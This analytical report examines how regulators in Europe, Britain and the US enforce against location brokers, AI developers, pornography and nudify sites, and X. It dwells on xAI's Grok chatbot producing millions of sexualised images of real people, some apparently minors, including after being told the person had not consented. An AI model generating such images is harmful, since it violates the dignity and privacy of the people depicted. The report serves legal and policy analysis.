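The FTC has since acted against several other location brokers, including X-Mode and InMarket in January 2024. Its orders restricted what they could sell and required them to delete data, but imposed no fines because these were first cases. Those brokers got their data mainly from phone apps rather than carriers, so the market still had a supply after the carriers ended their aggregator programs. Cushing and Masnick also list purchases of phone location data from brokers among ICE's surveillance spending.

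### Fines and supervision for AI developers

Unlike Clearview, chatbot developers want European customers, so regulators have more leverage over them. At the end of March 2023, Italy's privacy regulator, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and the company took ChatGPT offline in the country. The service returned four weeks later, after OpenAI had added age checks, clearer notices and a form that let Europeans object to the use of their data in training.

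The fine took until December 2024, when the Garante imposed €15 million on OpenAI for training on personal data without an adequate legal basis, poor transparency, weak age checks and failure to report a data breach. It also ordered a six-month public information campaign. OpenAI called the amount disproportionate, saying it was nearly twenty times its Italian revenue in the period concerned. A Rome court suspended the decision in March 2025 and annulled it a year later. Unless a higher court restores the fine, the four-week interruption in 2023 will have had more effect than the penalty.

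Other European fines have involved narrower failures. Financier Worldwide's *GDPR enforcement* (2026) lists a €5 million fine in Italy against the developer of a virtual companion that lacked working age checks. It also lists a fine of nearly €500,000 in Hamburg against a financial firm whose algorithm rejected credit card applications without human oversight or an adequate explanation. The Hamburg case is a good example of enforcement against a deployer because the firm knew its applicants, operated locally and could change its procedure without waiting for the software's developer.

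The ICO has preferred to supervise the largest developers, and in 2025 it chose 11 companies for this based on risk, UK market share and the sensitivity of their training data. *ICO secures data changes from 10 AI developers, turns to AI agents* (Stan, 2026) lists the ten that have changed how they handle personal data or promised to: Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Cohere, DeepSeek, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Stability AI. The ICO fined none of them under the program. It paused its work on the eleventh, xAI, when it opened a formal investigation into the company's Grok chatbot.

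Privacy Laws & Business' *ICO makes ten leading AI companies change course* reports that Anthropic rewrote its privacy policy for people who do not use its products, to explain why it processes their data at each stage of building a model. Apple has promised to add details of its purposes, safety measures and filters to its privacy documents, including the assessment that weighs its own interests against people's rights. These changes help people who want to object, but neither obviously alters what data goes into a model.

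The ICO also acknowledged that current training practices make it technically difficult to comply with British privacy law, and it has taken the problem to the government. To fine ten developers over training, the ICO would have had to prove that the practice was unlawful. Supervision let it obtain improvements without settling that question, but the developers can continue a practice whose legality is still in doubt.

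In *We're influencing change to AI products and services* (2026), the ICO described changes at Microsoft, LinkedIn and Meta, and said its interventions had stopped some data processing until the organizations could meet their legal obligations. For people whose posts a company wants to use for training, a pause before training starts is more useful than a fine afterwards, because developers cannot easily remove one person's data from a finished model.

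The ICO's fines have been slower to take effect. It issued £33.8 million in data protection fines in 2025–26, according to MLex's *UK regulator issued nearly £34m in data protection fines in 2025-2026* (2026), but £18.3 million of that (54%) was still under appeal in July. On numbers alone, supervision looks better, since ten companies changed course in about two years.

But the comparison unfairly favors supervision. The ICO is reporting on its own program, it counts promises as well as completed changes, and nobody outside the ICO has checked how much more control people now have over their data. Companies also agree most readily to easy changes, while the disputes that end in fines tend to involve something the company badly wants to keep. Clearview, for example, is very unlikely to have agreed to delete its database after meetings with a regulator.

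Supervision probably also depends on the regulator being able to open a formal case. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, told the Garante in January 2025 that European law did not apply to it, and the Garante ordered it to stop processing Italians' data. It is also among the ten companies that have cooperated in Britain. It may have changed its attitude after Italy's order, or the ICO's requests may have been easier to meet.

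Fines and appeals also produce rulings that supervision does not. The higher tribunal's decision on Clearview binds lower tribunals in later cases about foreign companies, unless the Court of Appeal overturns it. If the case returns to the lower tribunal, its judges will have to decide whether Clearview could lawfully build a commercial AI product from photographs scraped without consent. The ICO has left a similar question open with the ten developers.

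## Online-safety enforcement records

Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, has the same trouble collecting fines from foreign websites that European privacy regulators had with Clearview, but it can ask a court to block British access to a website. This power comes from the Online Safety Act 2023, which requires online services with British users to protect them from illegal content. Since July 2025, pornography sites have also had to check visitors' ages. Ofcom can fine a company, wherever it is based, up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

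### What Ofcom has imposed and collected

In an October 2026 letter to a House of Lords committee, Griffiths (2026), who runs Ofcom's online safety work, counted 31 fines on 11 providers, worth over £7 million. Two providers had paid £135,000 between them, less than 2% of that sum. There are more fines than providers partly because Ofcom fines a company separately for lacking age checks and for ignoring its demands for information. On November 30, Ofcom fined four pornography companies a further £875,000 (Ferguson, 2026, *Ofcom issues a further £875,000 of fines to four porn companies*).

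The table lists five cases in which the company's response is known or can be guessed.

| Company or service | Fines | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Itai Tech, operator of the nudify site Undress.cc | £55,000 | Paid and blocked UK visitors |
| Owner of the pornography site FTVGirls | £80,000 | Probably paid |
| AVS Group, pornography | £1.05 million | Added age checks but had not paid by spring 2026 |
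| A pornography provider fined in September 2026 | £730,000 | Added age checks |
| 4chan, a message board | £520,000 | Refused to pay |

The first and third rows come from *Adult sites brazenly 'ignore' Ofcom fines*, Hoddinott and Storey's report for the radio station LBC. Ofcom has not named the second company that paid, but *FTVGirls Owner Fined £80,000 by Ofcom for AV Failures* (McGrady, 2026) describes a fine equal to the difference between £135,000 and Itai Tech's payment.

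The largest of the early fines was £1.4 million, against the pornography company 8579 LLC. The September fine of £730,000 was £700,000 for having no age checks plus £30,000 for not answering a legally binding information request (Ofcom, 2026). The site had added age checks by the time Ofcom announced the penalty, so children gained some protection whether or not the company pays.

Nudify services turn an ordinary photograph of someone into a fake nude. Ofcom fined Itai Tech £50,000 because its site Undress.cc did not check users' ages, and £5,000 for failing to answer an information request. The larger fine enforced a duty to keep children from reaching pornography. A nudify site with good age checks would have met that duty even if its users made fake nudes of people without their consent.

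Ofcom has no such trouble collecting from the companies it has regulated for decades. It collected £47.1 million in penalties in the year to March 2026, including £45.6 million from telecoms and postal companies, according to its *Section 400 Licence Fees and Penalties Accounts* (2026). Those companies have British assets and have to deal with Ofcom every year. By contrast, nine of the companies fined under the Online Safety Act by June 2026 were based abroad or did not state where they were based, and their fines totalled £6.1 million, according to Ofcom's August reply, *Freedom of Information request* (2026).

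Until October, outsiders had difficulty learning any of this. Ofcom publishes the fines it imposes, but Antoniou (2026), in *Ofcom steps up Online Safety Act enforcement*, noted in March that Ofcom would not say whether companies had paid. It refused again in June and August, citing a law against disclosing information about particular businesses, although the August request had asked only for totals. In July, replying to another person in *Freedom of Information request* (2026), Ofcom admitted that it had not begun recovery proceedings in any court and had no policy on recovering unpaid fines. The Lords committee obtained the total by asking for it.

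Ofcom's enforcement director, Suzanne Cater, told LBC that the regulator measures success by the changes companies make, not by money recovered. That is a reasonable standard, and Ofcom does better by it than by money recovered. *Ofcom Concedes Defeat in 4chan Case* (Tsai, 2026) quotes a report of evidence that Ofcom's chief executive, Melanie Dawes, gave to a House of Commons committee on October 20. According to that report, four of the penalized sites had blocked British visitors and three were running unchanged. That probably leaves four of the 11 providers, and at least two of those had added age checks.

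### Why a company can comply late and never pay

Ofcom's strongest power is to ask a court for business disruption measures, which can require internet providers to block a site in the UK or other firms to stop helping it earn money there. But these measures require a continuing breach of the Act, and Ofcom's *What happens when a company doesn’t pay a fine* (2026) explains that an unpaid fine alone is not enough.

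A foreign company can therefore ignore the rules while Ofcom investigates, add age checks or block British visitors when a court order looks likely, and then ignore the fine. The fine was supposed to punish past violations. If the company doesn't pay it, it pays only what compliance would have cost from the start and keeps whatever it earned in the meantime. AVS was in roughly this position in spring 2026, with working age checks and an unpaid bill of about £1 million.

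Griffiths asked the Lords committee to consider several changes. Under these changes, Ofcom could seek a block over non-payment alone, and courts could make an order against a site that has withdrawn from Britain but could easily return. Interim orders would require only grounds for suspecting a breach, because Ofcom now needs almost as much evidence for them as for final orders. Courts could also issue orders that automatically cover copies of a blocked site at new addresses. Ofcom might also gain the power to order urgent action itself, since going to court is slow.

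Blocking for non-payment would work best against companies that want British customers, such as AVS. It would do little to a company that has already blocked the UK. A fair objection is that blocking a site to collect a debt would cut adults off from it even though it now obeys the law. Ofcom does not need a new power to act against the three sites that had changed nothing, because it can already go to court over a continuing breach.

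Ofcom's chair, Ian Cheshire, told the Commons committee that the regulator would not give up when it "hit the limits of the Act", and gave a suicide forum as an example (Digital, Culture, Media and Sport Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026)).

Large platforms have instead gone to court. Meta, X and TikTok lost a challenge to Ofcom's demands for data on how they moderate content, according to Law360's *Meta, X, TikTok Lose Fight Over Ofcom Data Demands*. In a separate case, Meta argues that Ofcom gave itself the power to impose fines of unprecedented size (Law360, *Meta Challenges Ofcom's Worldwide Revenue Fine Formula*). Griffiths expects large firms to be more likely to pay fines, since they tend to have British assets that Ofcom can pursue. This is untested, because all the fines so far have gone to smaller services. The investigation that Ofcom (2026) opened in September into Aylo, the company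 behind Pornhub, could be a test.

### 4chan's refusal

4chan is an American message board where people post anonymously. Ofcom fined it £520,000, and when the regulator renewed its demand for payment, 4chan's lawyer, Preston Byrne, replied with another picture of a hamster, generated by AI, according to Scottish Legal News' *And finally… spin your wheels*.

4chan had also sued Ofcom in a federal court in Washington, D.C., in 2025. Byrne (2026), in *Ofcom Concedes Defeat in the 4chan Case*, quotes the court's observation that 4chan says it has no presence, infrastructure or operations abroad. Ofcom would therefore probably have to enforce any judgment in the United States, where 4chan could claim the protection of American courts. Byrne infers from this that Ofcom would lose. In the quoted passage, the court said only that 4chan could raise its defenses if Ofcom sought enforcement, and its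 decision did not depend on that point. Byrne is probably still right that Ofcom would lose, because American courts have traditionally refused to enforce other countries' penalties.

Dawes told the Commons committee that if foreign courts got in its way, Ofcom might at some point have to accept that "we won't be able to recover that money". Byrne called this an admission of defeat, but it concerns only the money. If 4chan is still in breach, Ofcom can ask a British court to order British internet providers to block it, without an American court's agreement. A judge might not think it proportionate to block a whole forum when most of its posts are presumably legal, and determined visitors could get around the block with a virtual private network.

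Two bills in the US Congress, the GRANITE Act and the HOMEFRONT Act, would go beyond protecting American companies from collection by removing foreign regulators' immunity, so that Americans who receive orders from those regulators could sue them in federal court. A regulator considering a small fine on an American website would then risk losing a lawsuit over a fine it cannot collect.

### Who is the "provider" of X?

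Ofcom often struggles to find out who owns a site because some owners register companies in places where public records contain little information. The European Commission knew who owned X but had to decide how many of the companies above it in the ownership chain to hold responsible.

On December 5, 2025, the European Commission fined X €120 million in its first decision of this kind under the Digital Services Act. *Commission Decision* (2025) divides the fine among three infringements. Of the total, €45 million was for X's blue checkmark. X, then called Twitter, had given the badge only to people whose identity it had confirmed, but from November 2022 it sold nearly the same badge for $7.99 a month after very limited checks. The Commission found that this deceived users. It added €35 million because X's public archive of advertisements was hard to search and unreliable, and €40 million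 because X obstructed researchers entitled to its public data.

The Act imposes these duties on the "provider" of a platform but does not define the word. An Irish company, X Internet Unlimited Company, offers X to Europeans. Its ultimate parent was X Holdings Corp. until March 2025, when Elon Musk combined the social network with his AI company under X.AI Holdings Corp. In July 2024 the Commission took the view that the provider was Musk together with everything he controlled. It called this the "Musk Group", which included the rocket maker SpaceX, the brain-implant company Neuralink and a tunneling firm.

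X objected that the Commission had designated only the Irish company as the operator of a very large platform, so nobody else could be in breach. It also argued that companies in unrelated businesses do not provide a social network, and that EU case law requires a link between a company's business and the infringement.

The Commission answered that the Act regulates an activity, whatever the legal form of those who carry it out. If a subsidiary follows its parent's instructions, the law is effective only if it applies to the parent. A provider can therefore be an "economic unit" made up of several companies and the person who controls them. The Commission borrowed this idea from competition law, in which the EU courts presume that a parent decides how a wholly owned subsidiary behaves, unless the parent proves otherwise. It rejected the case X relied on because that case concerned the reverse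 situation, in which a subsidiary is made to answer for its parent.

For Musk personally, the Commission relied on his control of the companies and on his own posts. In them he announced the checkmark changes and xAI's purchase of X, and explained why researchers and developers would lose free access to data.

The Commission addressed its decision to the Irish company, X Holdings Corp., X.AI Holdings Corp. and Musk. All four are jointly liable, so the Commission can demand the whole €120 million from any of them. It left out SpaceX and the others, even though it rejected the argument that they had to have a link to the infringement. This was sensible because every added defendant is another party that can appeal, and a tunneling company could only have helped pay the fine.

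The Commission's broad approach affects how large a fine can be, but it made little difference to the fines in this case. The Act caps each fine at 6% of the provider's worldwide turnover, which the Commission considers to be the turnover of everything Musk controls. The Commission asked for that figure, but X supplied only the turnover of X Holdings Corp. The Commission then set fines below 6% of even this smaller figure, so it did not have to prove the larger one. A fine large enough to matter to the whole group would exceed that limit, and the Commission would then have to defend its broader calculation.

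Musk did not respond to the charges, and the companies' lawyers had no authority to act for him. X has asked the EU's General Court to annul the decision. If the court decides that a controlling shareholder cannot be a provider, the Commission can still pursue the Irish company, which has a European address and a business to protect. If the court agrees with the Commission, regulators will be able to overcome the common defense that a local subsidiary has no money or makes no decisions, but only when they can identify the owner.

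### The Take It Down Act

The American Take It Down Act, signed in May 2025, divides responsibility for intimate images between the people who post them and the platforms that carry them. It covers real photographs and AI-made fakes of identifiable people.

| | People who post | Platforms |
|---|---|---|
| Duty | Not to knowingly publish intimate images without the consent of the person shown | Remove the image within 48 hours of a valid request, and make reasonable efforts to remove identical copies |
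| Enforcer | Justice Department | FTC |
| Penalty | Up to two years in prison, or three if the person is a minor | Civil penalties of more than $50,000 per violation |
| In force since | May 2025 | May 2026 |

The two duties fail in different circumstances. Prosecution fails when the person who posted an image is anonymous or abroad, but the victim can still have the image removed. If a platform is slow or never receives a request, prosecutors can still charge the person who posted the image. Section 230 does not block the criminal cases, because it has always exempted federal crimes. This arrangement is close to the one recommended in work that models independent enforcers, and much closer than having two agencies seek payment from the same defendant.

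The first known conviction under the Act came in April 2026, a month before the platforms' duty began. James Strahler, of Columbus, Ohio, pleaded guilty to publishing AI-made sexual images, cyberstalking, and producing obscene images of child sexual abuse. Prosecutors said he had more than two dozen AI tools on his phone. None of the companies behind them was charged. Prosecutors could have charged Strahler with cyberstalking without the Act, and that offence carries up to five years in prison, more than the new one does. The Act will matter more when someone posts a single fake and never contacts the victim.

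Shortly before the Take It Down Act's removal duty took effect, the FTC wrote to more than a dozen companies, including Meta, TikTok and X, to remind them of it. A reminder is an easy way to get large companies to build a complaints form. It probably does little about small sites, often abroad, that exist to host nonconsensual intimate images. The Act covers these sites too, but the FTC will have the same trouble as Ofcom in collecting penalties from them.

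The 48-hour limit gives platforms little time to act but can still be too slow to protect a victim. In the *Russmedia* case, removal within an hour was already too late to prevent copies. The Act also encourages removal, because a platform risks a penalty for leaving an image up but is protected if it removes a lawful image in good faith. Platforms will therefore remove too much when they are unsure, and the Act provides no penalty specifically for false requests.

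Britain is adding a similar layer of enforcement. In September 2026, Ofcom (2026) warned platforms that they had a few weeks to introduce safeguards against the spread of illegal intimate images, including deepfakes.

Neither half of the American Act covers a service that makes a fake nude and shows it only to the customer who asked for it, and the person depicted may not know the image exists. The service has not published the image, and it may not be a covered platform if it does not carry other people's posts.

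### Pursuing the businesses around a nudify service

A nudify service depends on hosting companies to run its software, advertising networks and app stores to reach customers, and payment firms to charge them. Most of these businesses are large, easy to find and concerned about their reputations.

San Francisco's city attorney, David Chiu, sued the companies behind 16 nudify websites in August 2024. The sites had received more than 200 million visits in the first half of that year. By the middle of 2025, his office reported that ten of them were offline or no longer reachable from California. One operator, Briver, agreed to pay $100,000 and stop running nudify sites. The complaint describes another defendant, Itai Tech, as a British company, which may be why Ofcom, unusually, was able to collect its fine.

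Double coverage therefore seems to have been useful in the case of Itai Tech. One enforcer was pursuing children's access to the site, and the other was pursuing the fake images themselves. But each could change only what the site offered to people in its own jurisdiction. A site that blocks visitors from Britain or California can keep making fake nude images of people who live there for customers elsewhere.

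In June 2025, Meta sued Joy Timeline, a Hong Kong company that makes nudify apps under the name CrushAI and had advertised them on Facebook and Instagram. The researcher Alexios Mantzarlis had found more than 8,000 such advertisements in the first two weeks of that year. Meta said it kept removing them but the company kept returning with new accounts, and it asked the Hong Kong court to stop the company from advertising. Meta was an unusual plaintiff because it had also been paid to show the advertisements. A victory would cut off one way for Joy Timeline to reach customers but would not shut down the apps.

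Apple and Google have acted against nudify apps, which can make people in photographs appear undressed, mostly after outsiders publicized them. Apple removed several in April 2024 after the news site 404 Media reported on them. In January 2026 the Tech Transparency Project, an American watchdog group, found 47 such apps in Apple's store and 55 in Google's. Apple said it removed 28, and Google suspended some. The group counted 705 million downloads, but that figure exaggerates the problem because many of the apps are general image editors that most people use for other things. Still, the number of apps it found less than two years after the first removals suggests that the stores were not looking for them systematically.

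Payment firms have more power than the record so far shows. In August 2025, attorneys general from 47 American states and territories asked them to stop serving nudify sites and asked search engines to restrict the results, though they could not order either. A strong precedent dates from December 2020, when Visa and Mastercard stopped processing payments on Pornhub after a newspaper exposed videos of abuse there. Within days, Pornhub had deleted millions of videos from unverified users, which years of complaints had not achieved. Nudify services are harder to cut off because some take cryptocurrency and others send payments through websites that appear to sell something else.

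Withdrawing a technical service can also be decisive. MrDeepFakes, then the best-known site for sharing deepfake pornography, closed for good in May 2025. Its operators blamed data loss and a service provider that had cut them off. The site was for publishing fakes rather than making them, and a collection built up over years is much harder to replace than an app.

The nudify market has survived these enforcement actions. Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception, counted 85 nudify sites in July 2025, almost a year after San Francisco sued. Together they averaged 18.5 million visitors a month. Amazon or Cloudflare provided hosting or delivery for 62 of the sites, and 54 let customers sign in with a Google account. The 16 sites in San Francisco's suit had averaged about 33 million visits a month, but this is weak evidence that use fell, because one figure is for visits and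 the other for visitors, and the lists of sites differ.

San Francisco's suit has the best record of making particular services unavailable, with ten of 16 sites gone from at least California. It probably did less to reduce the total supply, since a new site needs only a web address and freely available software. Intermediaries are more likely to reduce it, because new sites depend on the same few hosting companies, sign-in services and card networks. But these companies have mostly acted on one report at a time, and they can cut off a customer without a hearing, which is a serious drawback when they pick the wrong one.

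## Grok's sexualised images: one system under many regimes

Most nudify sites are small, and enforcers often cannot tell who owns them. But they knew who owned Grok, xAI's chatbot, which also works inside X. One corporate group was creator, deployer and distributor. Musk's SpaceX took over the group in February 2026, and xAI is now called SpaceX Super Intelligence.

In December 2025 the group opened Grok's image generation and editing to every X user, according to Virginia's complaint, which OPB's *Sexual images from Elon Musk’s AI chatbot harmed consumers* (2026) summarizes. Users found they could reply to a stranger's photograph, tag Grok's account and ask it to undress the person. The account then posted the result in the same conversation, where the person and their followers could see it.

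### Counting the images

The most quoted estimate comes from the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group that X once sued. Its researchers drew a random sample of 20,000 images from the roughly 4.6 million that Grok's account posted between December 29 and January 8. With help from AI software, they judged 65% of the sample to be sexualized, a category that included people in underwear or swimwear. That share implies about 3 million sexualized images in total. In 101 of the sampled images the person appeared to be a child, which implies about 23,000 in total.

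The estimate for children is the less certain of the two, because each sampled image represents 231 others. Sampling error alone could put the true number between about 19,000 and 28,000, and judging age from a picture adds more error.

The New York Times estimated, more conservatively, that Grok posted 1.8 million sexualized images of women in nine days, or 41% of its output. CCDH also counted images of men and children. Neither figure is a count of victims. CCDH did not examine users' requests, so its total includes images of people who wanted them made and of people who do not exist. Even if only one in ten of the images CCDH counted showed a real person who had not agreed to it, Grok would still have posted 300,000 such images in eleven days.

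CCDH also found that nearly 30% of the images of children were still visible in X posts a week or more after its researchers had identified them, according to *Virginia sues SpaceX, Grok for AI-generated, nonconsensual sexualized images* (Willis, 2026). Some images that X had marked as removed still opened at their own web addresses.

### What the company changed, and whether it held

On January 9, X began allowing only paying subscribers to request images from Grok's account. Subscribers could still use it to undress strangers in images, and the stand-alone Grok app still offered free image editing. Five days later, X announced that the account would no longer put real people into revealing clothes for any user, and that it would block such images in countries where they were illegal. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) notes that the changes reportedly did not cover the Grok assistant inside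 X. On the morning of January 15, users in Britain, France and Belgium could reportedly still make swimwear pictures of real people.

In the most systematic test, nine Reuters reporters gave Grok clothed photographs of themselves and one another, asked for sexualized versions, and told it that the person pictured had not consented. Grok produced the images for 45 of 55 requests (82%) in mid-January and 29 of 43 (67%) in late January. With so few requests, the drop may be due to chance. Rival chatbots refused the same requests.

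Reuters published these results in February, but later summaries often omit the date. The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026) repeated the finding in October without saying when the tests took place, so readers could easily mistake it for a new one. The evidence for later months is thinner. In June, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) described an investigation that found explicit images still on Grok's platform, though some may have dated from before the restrictions.

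Ofcom's researchers tested X and Grok in February and March, using their own accounts and devices, according to the policy tracker Digital Policy Alert (2026). The regulator has published a finding about age checks on X, but none about whether Grok still generates images that undress people.

### Who acted, and against whom

The table lists the main actions. The source for Ofcom's case is its *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), which concerns X's Irish subsidiary.

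| Regime | Who acted | Target | Date in 2026 | Status in early December |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online safety, UK | Ofcom | X | January 12 | Open, narrowed on October 14, no provisional notice by then |
| Platform law, EU | European Commission | X | January 26 | Open |
| Data protection, UK | ICO | X and xAI | February 3 | No outcome announced |
| Data protection, EU | Ireland's Data Protection Commission | X | February 17 | No decision announced |
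| Criminal, France | Paris prosecutors | X and its managers, including Musk | Office search on February 3 | Musk missed an April interview; no trial |
| Blocking orders | Indonesia and Malaysia | Grok | January 10 and 11 | Lifted within about three weeks |
| State law, US | California's attorney general | xAI | January 14 | No suit by late November |
| State law, US | 35 attorneys general, by letter | xAI | January 23 | Two signatories have sued |
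| Consumer protection, US | Virginia and Oregon | SpaceX, X and xAI | November 23 | Newly filed |
| Civil, Netherlands | Offlimits, a charity | xAI and X | March 26 | Court order, with penalties of €100,000 a day |
| Civil, US | People shown in images | xAI, in some cases X | From January | No damages reported |
| Civil, UK | Jess Asato, a member of Parliament | xAI | June | No judgment reported |
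| Contract, US | xAI | Ashley St. Clair, a user | January 15 | No judgment reported |

The Paris prosecutors had been investigating X's algorithms since 2025 and added Grok's images to the case. Le Monde reported in March that the prosecutors suspected Musk of encouraging the scandal to raise X's value. They invited him to a voluntary interview on April 20, and he did not attend. Their case is the only public action in the table that puts Musk himself at risk, but he lives outside France.

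The attorneys general of 35 American states and territories wrote to xAI in January. *Attorney General Schwalb Demands That X Stop Flood*, from the DC Attorney General's office, lists their demands, which included deleting the existing images, acting against the users who made them, and letting all X users decide whether Grok may edit their posts. According to *35 State AGs Don’t Grok xAI, Issue Letter of Concern*, from the law firm Kelley Drye, the attorneys general thought Grok deserved "special attention" even though other AI services had similar problems.

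Virginia and Oregon sued ten months later. Virginia seeks up to $2,500 for each willful violation of its consumer protection law, and Oregon wants the company to give up its profits from the tool, according to *Oregon sues Musk company over tool on X* (Nanguneri, 2026). Both states accuse the companies of advertising the products as safe. Section 230 is a weaker defense against claims about a company's own promises than against claims about what users posted. But even ten thousand willful violations would bring Virginia at most $25 million, and the court will first have to decide whether a violation is an image, an advertisement or a misled customer.

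Virginia's complaint goes further, alleging that Musk led a decision to win users with sexual content, although the state did not name him as a defendant. The Record's *State AGs sue SpaceX for Grok chatbot’s generation of non-consensual sexual images* (2026) quotes the complaint's claim that "weak safeguards were not a failure but a feature".

Private plaintiffs have made a wider range of claims. In March, three young people from Tennessee sued xAI over sexual images of them as minors, and the city of Baltimore also sued. Law360's *XAI Trained Grok On Child Sex Abuse Images, Survivor Says* describes a proposed class action from August, which alleged that xAI trains Grok on its own abusive output. Computer Weekly's *Labour MP Jess Asato launches legal action over Grok deepfakes* (2026) reports that Asato's claim in Britain, over sexualized images and videos of her, focuses on the design choices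 behind Grok. A ruling for her would help other victims, because English courts have not yet decided whether an AI developer is liable for what its users generate.

### Why Ofcom could pursue X but not xAI

Ofcom wrote to X on January 5 and opened its case a week later. It also questioned xAI, which replied on January 9. On February 3, Ofcom (2026) said it did not have the power to investigate the stand-alone Grok service for creating illegal images.

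The Online Safety Act covers services where users can see one another's content, search services, and services that publish pornography. It does not cover a chatbot that interacts only with the person using it, does not search several websites or databases, and cannot produce pornography. Grok on X is clearly covered because its account posts pictures where other users see them. In the stand-alone app, Grok can show the same picture to a single user, in which case the Act applies only if the picture is pornographic or the app lets users share it with one another.

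Even if a picture was pornographic, Ofcom could enforce only the duty to check users' ages, as it did against Undress.cc, and that duty does not protect the person depicted.

The ICO has no such limit, because data protection law applies to anyone who processes personal data, which includes photographs of identifiable people. The ICO (2026) is therefore investigating both companies, covering Grok's development as well as its deployment. It is asking whether they used people's data lawfully, fairly and transparently, and whether they built in safeguards against harmful images.

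| What Grok does | Ofcom | ICO | British criminal law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posts an undressed picture on X | Can act against X | Can act against X and xAI | Covers the person who asked, since February 6 |
| Makes a pornographic picture in the app, for one customer | Can act only over age checks | Can act against xAI | Covers the person who asked, since February 6 |
| Makes an underwear picture in the app, for one customer | Cannot act | Can act against xAI | Covers the person who asked, since February 6 |

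In principle this is a good division of labor, since the privacy regulator covers the creator that the online-safety regulator cannot reach. The law firm Macfarlanes, in *X marks the spot*, called the ICO's route arguably the more straightforward one because its legal questions are not new. But ten months later the ICO had announced no result. Unlike Ofcom, it cannot ask a court to block a service, and its maximum fine is 4% of worldwide turnover rather than 10%.

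The formal investigation also had a cost, because the ICO paused its supervision of xAI when it opened the case.

The EU has a similar gap. The Data Protection Commission (2026), the lead EU data protection regulator for X, is examining only X's Irish company and Grok's functions inside X. The European Commission's case under the Digital Services Act also concerns the social network. Very large platforms must assess the risks of their services and related systems each year, but Vergnolle (2026) points out in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* that none of X's three reports mentioned Grok. She argues that they should have covered Grok because it is either part of X or a related system.

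One of those reports rated the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". Vergnolle also cites internal documents suggesting that Grok's safety team had two or three members for most of 2025.

### Repairs to the law

Britain's quickest fix was a new offence for users. Since February 6, 2026, it has been a crime under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 to create or request an intimate image of an adult without their consent, according to *ICO announces investigation into Grok* (2026) from the technology-law society SCL. Sharing one was already illegal. The new offence covers private chatbot conversations, which are outside Ofcom's powers, but no one can prosecute until someone learns that the image exists.

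In February the government also promised to use its Crime and Policing Bill to put every AI chatbot under the Online Safety Act's duties on illegal content. That would let Ofcom ask xAI the questions it now asks X. The new duties would apply only to later conduct, so they would not help in the present case.

A separate British plan to ban nudification tools may not cover Grok, because Grok has many other uses. *UK steps up action on AI deepfakes as Ofcom probes X* raised this doubt in January. A ban on tools made for undressing people would apply to the smallest firms in the market but not to the service that produced the most images.

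The EU chose broader wording. Since December 2, its AI Act has banned placing on the market, putting into service or using a system that makes realistic intimate images, video or audio of an identifiable person without explicit consent. The ban also covers child sexual abuse material, and fines reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover (Faisal, 2026, *EU Bans AI 'Nudify' Apps and Non-Consensual Sexual Deepfakes From December 2*). A general-purpose system can stay on the market if its provider builds in adequate safeguards, such as detecting abuse (Kitson, 2026, *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*).

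This closes the stand-alone gap for nudity, because the ban applies whether or not anyone shares the picture. But the ban covers intimate parts and sexually explicit activity, and many of the images CCDH counted showed people in swimwear or underwear. British criminal law is wider here, since it generally treats a body covered only by underwear as exposed. A large share of the 3 million images could therefore fall outside the EU ban, though other laws may still apply.

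It is also unclear how much protection counts as adequate. The Swedish site Techkoll's *EU förbjuder AI-appar som skapar sexuella bilder utan samtycke från i dag* (2026) reports that the Commission is taking comments on draft guidelines until January 8, 2027. A rule requiring systems to refuse all edits that remove clothing would be simple to check. A standard that tolerates some failures needs a test, and a reasonable start would be to count how many repeated requests succeed, as Reuters did.

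Nine of the ten most popular nudification sites were still available in the EU the day after the ban took effect, according to *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (NewsIreland.EU, 2026), though one day is too short to judge a law. The Commission has meanwhile asked Apple, Google and Meta how they keep such apps off their platforms (Benton, 2026, *The EU ban on sexualised AI deepfake apps takes effect*). Working through these companies is probably the more promising approach to small foreign sites.

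Vergnolle doubts that the EU needed a new ban when it had not finished enforcing its existing rules. She is right about X, which the Digital Services Act already covered. But for a chatbot in its own app, the older law offered victims little beyond a privacy complaint, so the ban adds something there. In the United States, Minnesota's ban on undressing tools has the same aim, and xAI is still challenging it with the Justice Department's support.

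### The companies' case against their own liability

X maintained from the start that users are responsible. Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026) quotes an early January warning from X's safety team that anyone who prompted Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it. Musk described failures as bugs that the company fixes immediately. SpaceX replied to Virginia and Oregon that the people involved had deliberately broken its terms and worked hard to get around its safeguards, according to the blog Bearing Drift's *States Escalate AI Deepfake Crackdown as Oregon and Virginia Sue SpaceX* (2026). The company also said that it acts against their accounts and notifies the police.

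This is partly correct. Users typed the requests, most of them knew what they were asking for, and British law now treats them as offenders. Participants in the Zurich delegation experiments would probably have blamed them too. No safeguard stops every determined person, as xAI argued in the Dutch case.

The evidence doesn't fit well with the claim that people had to work around safeguards. After the company had announced its restrictions, Reuters' reporters still succeeded most of the time with ordinary requests, even though they said outright that the person had not consented. Three million images in eleven days is also too many for a small group of skilled abusers. Rival products refused the same requests, so refusing them was technically possible.

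Enforcing only against users would also overwhelm the authorities. Even if the average offender had made a hundred images, the 3 million would have come from 30,000 people in many countries, often behind anonymous accounts. A single change to Grok's software affects all of them at once, which is the strongest reason to hold xAI responsible as well, whether or not it wanted the images.

X cannot easily use the usual platform defense that it only carries what others post, because Grok's own account posted these images and the same group runs both Grok and X. The companies still have some room to make that argument under Section 230, because users requested the images.

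xAI has used its contract with users against a person who complained. Ashley St. Clair, a writer who has a child with Musk, sued it in New York on January 15, alleging that Grok had made sexual images of her, including one based on a photograph of her at 14. xAI sued her in federal court in Texas the same day, on the ground that its terms of service required her to bring any claim there. Terms like these can bring double coverage of an unwelcome kind, with the victim paying lawyers in two states. A person who has never used Grok or X has not accepted the terms, which makes her position better than a customer's.

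### How long each step took

The surge that CCDH measured began on December 29, so the table counts from that day.

| Step | Date | Days elapsed |
|---|---|---|
| Ofcom contacts X | January 5 | 7 |
| X limits Grok's image replies to subscribers | January 9 | 11 |
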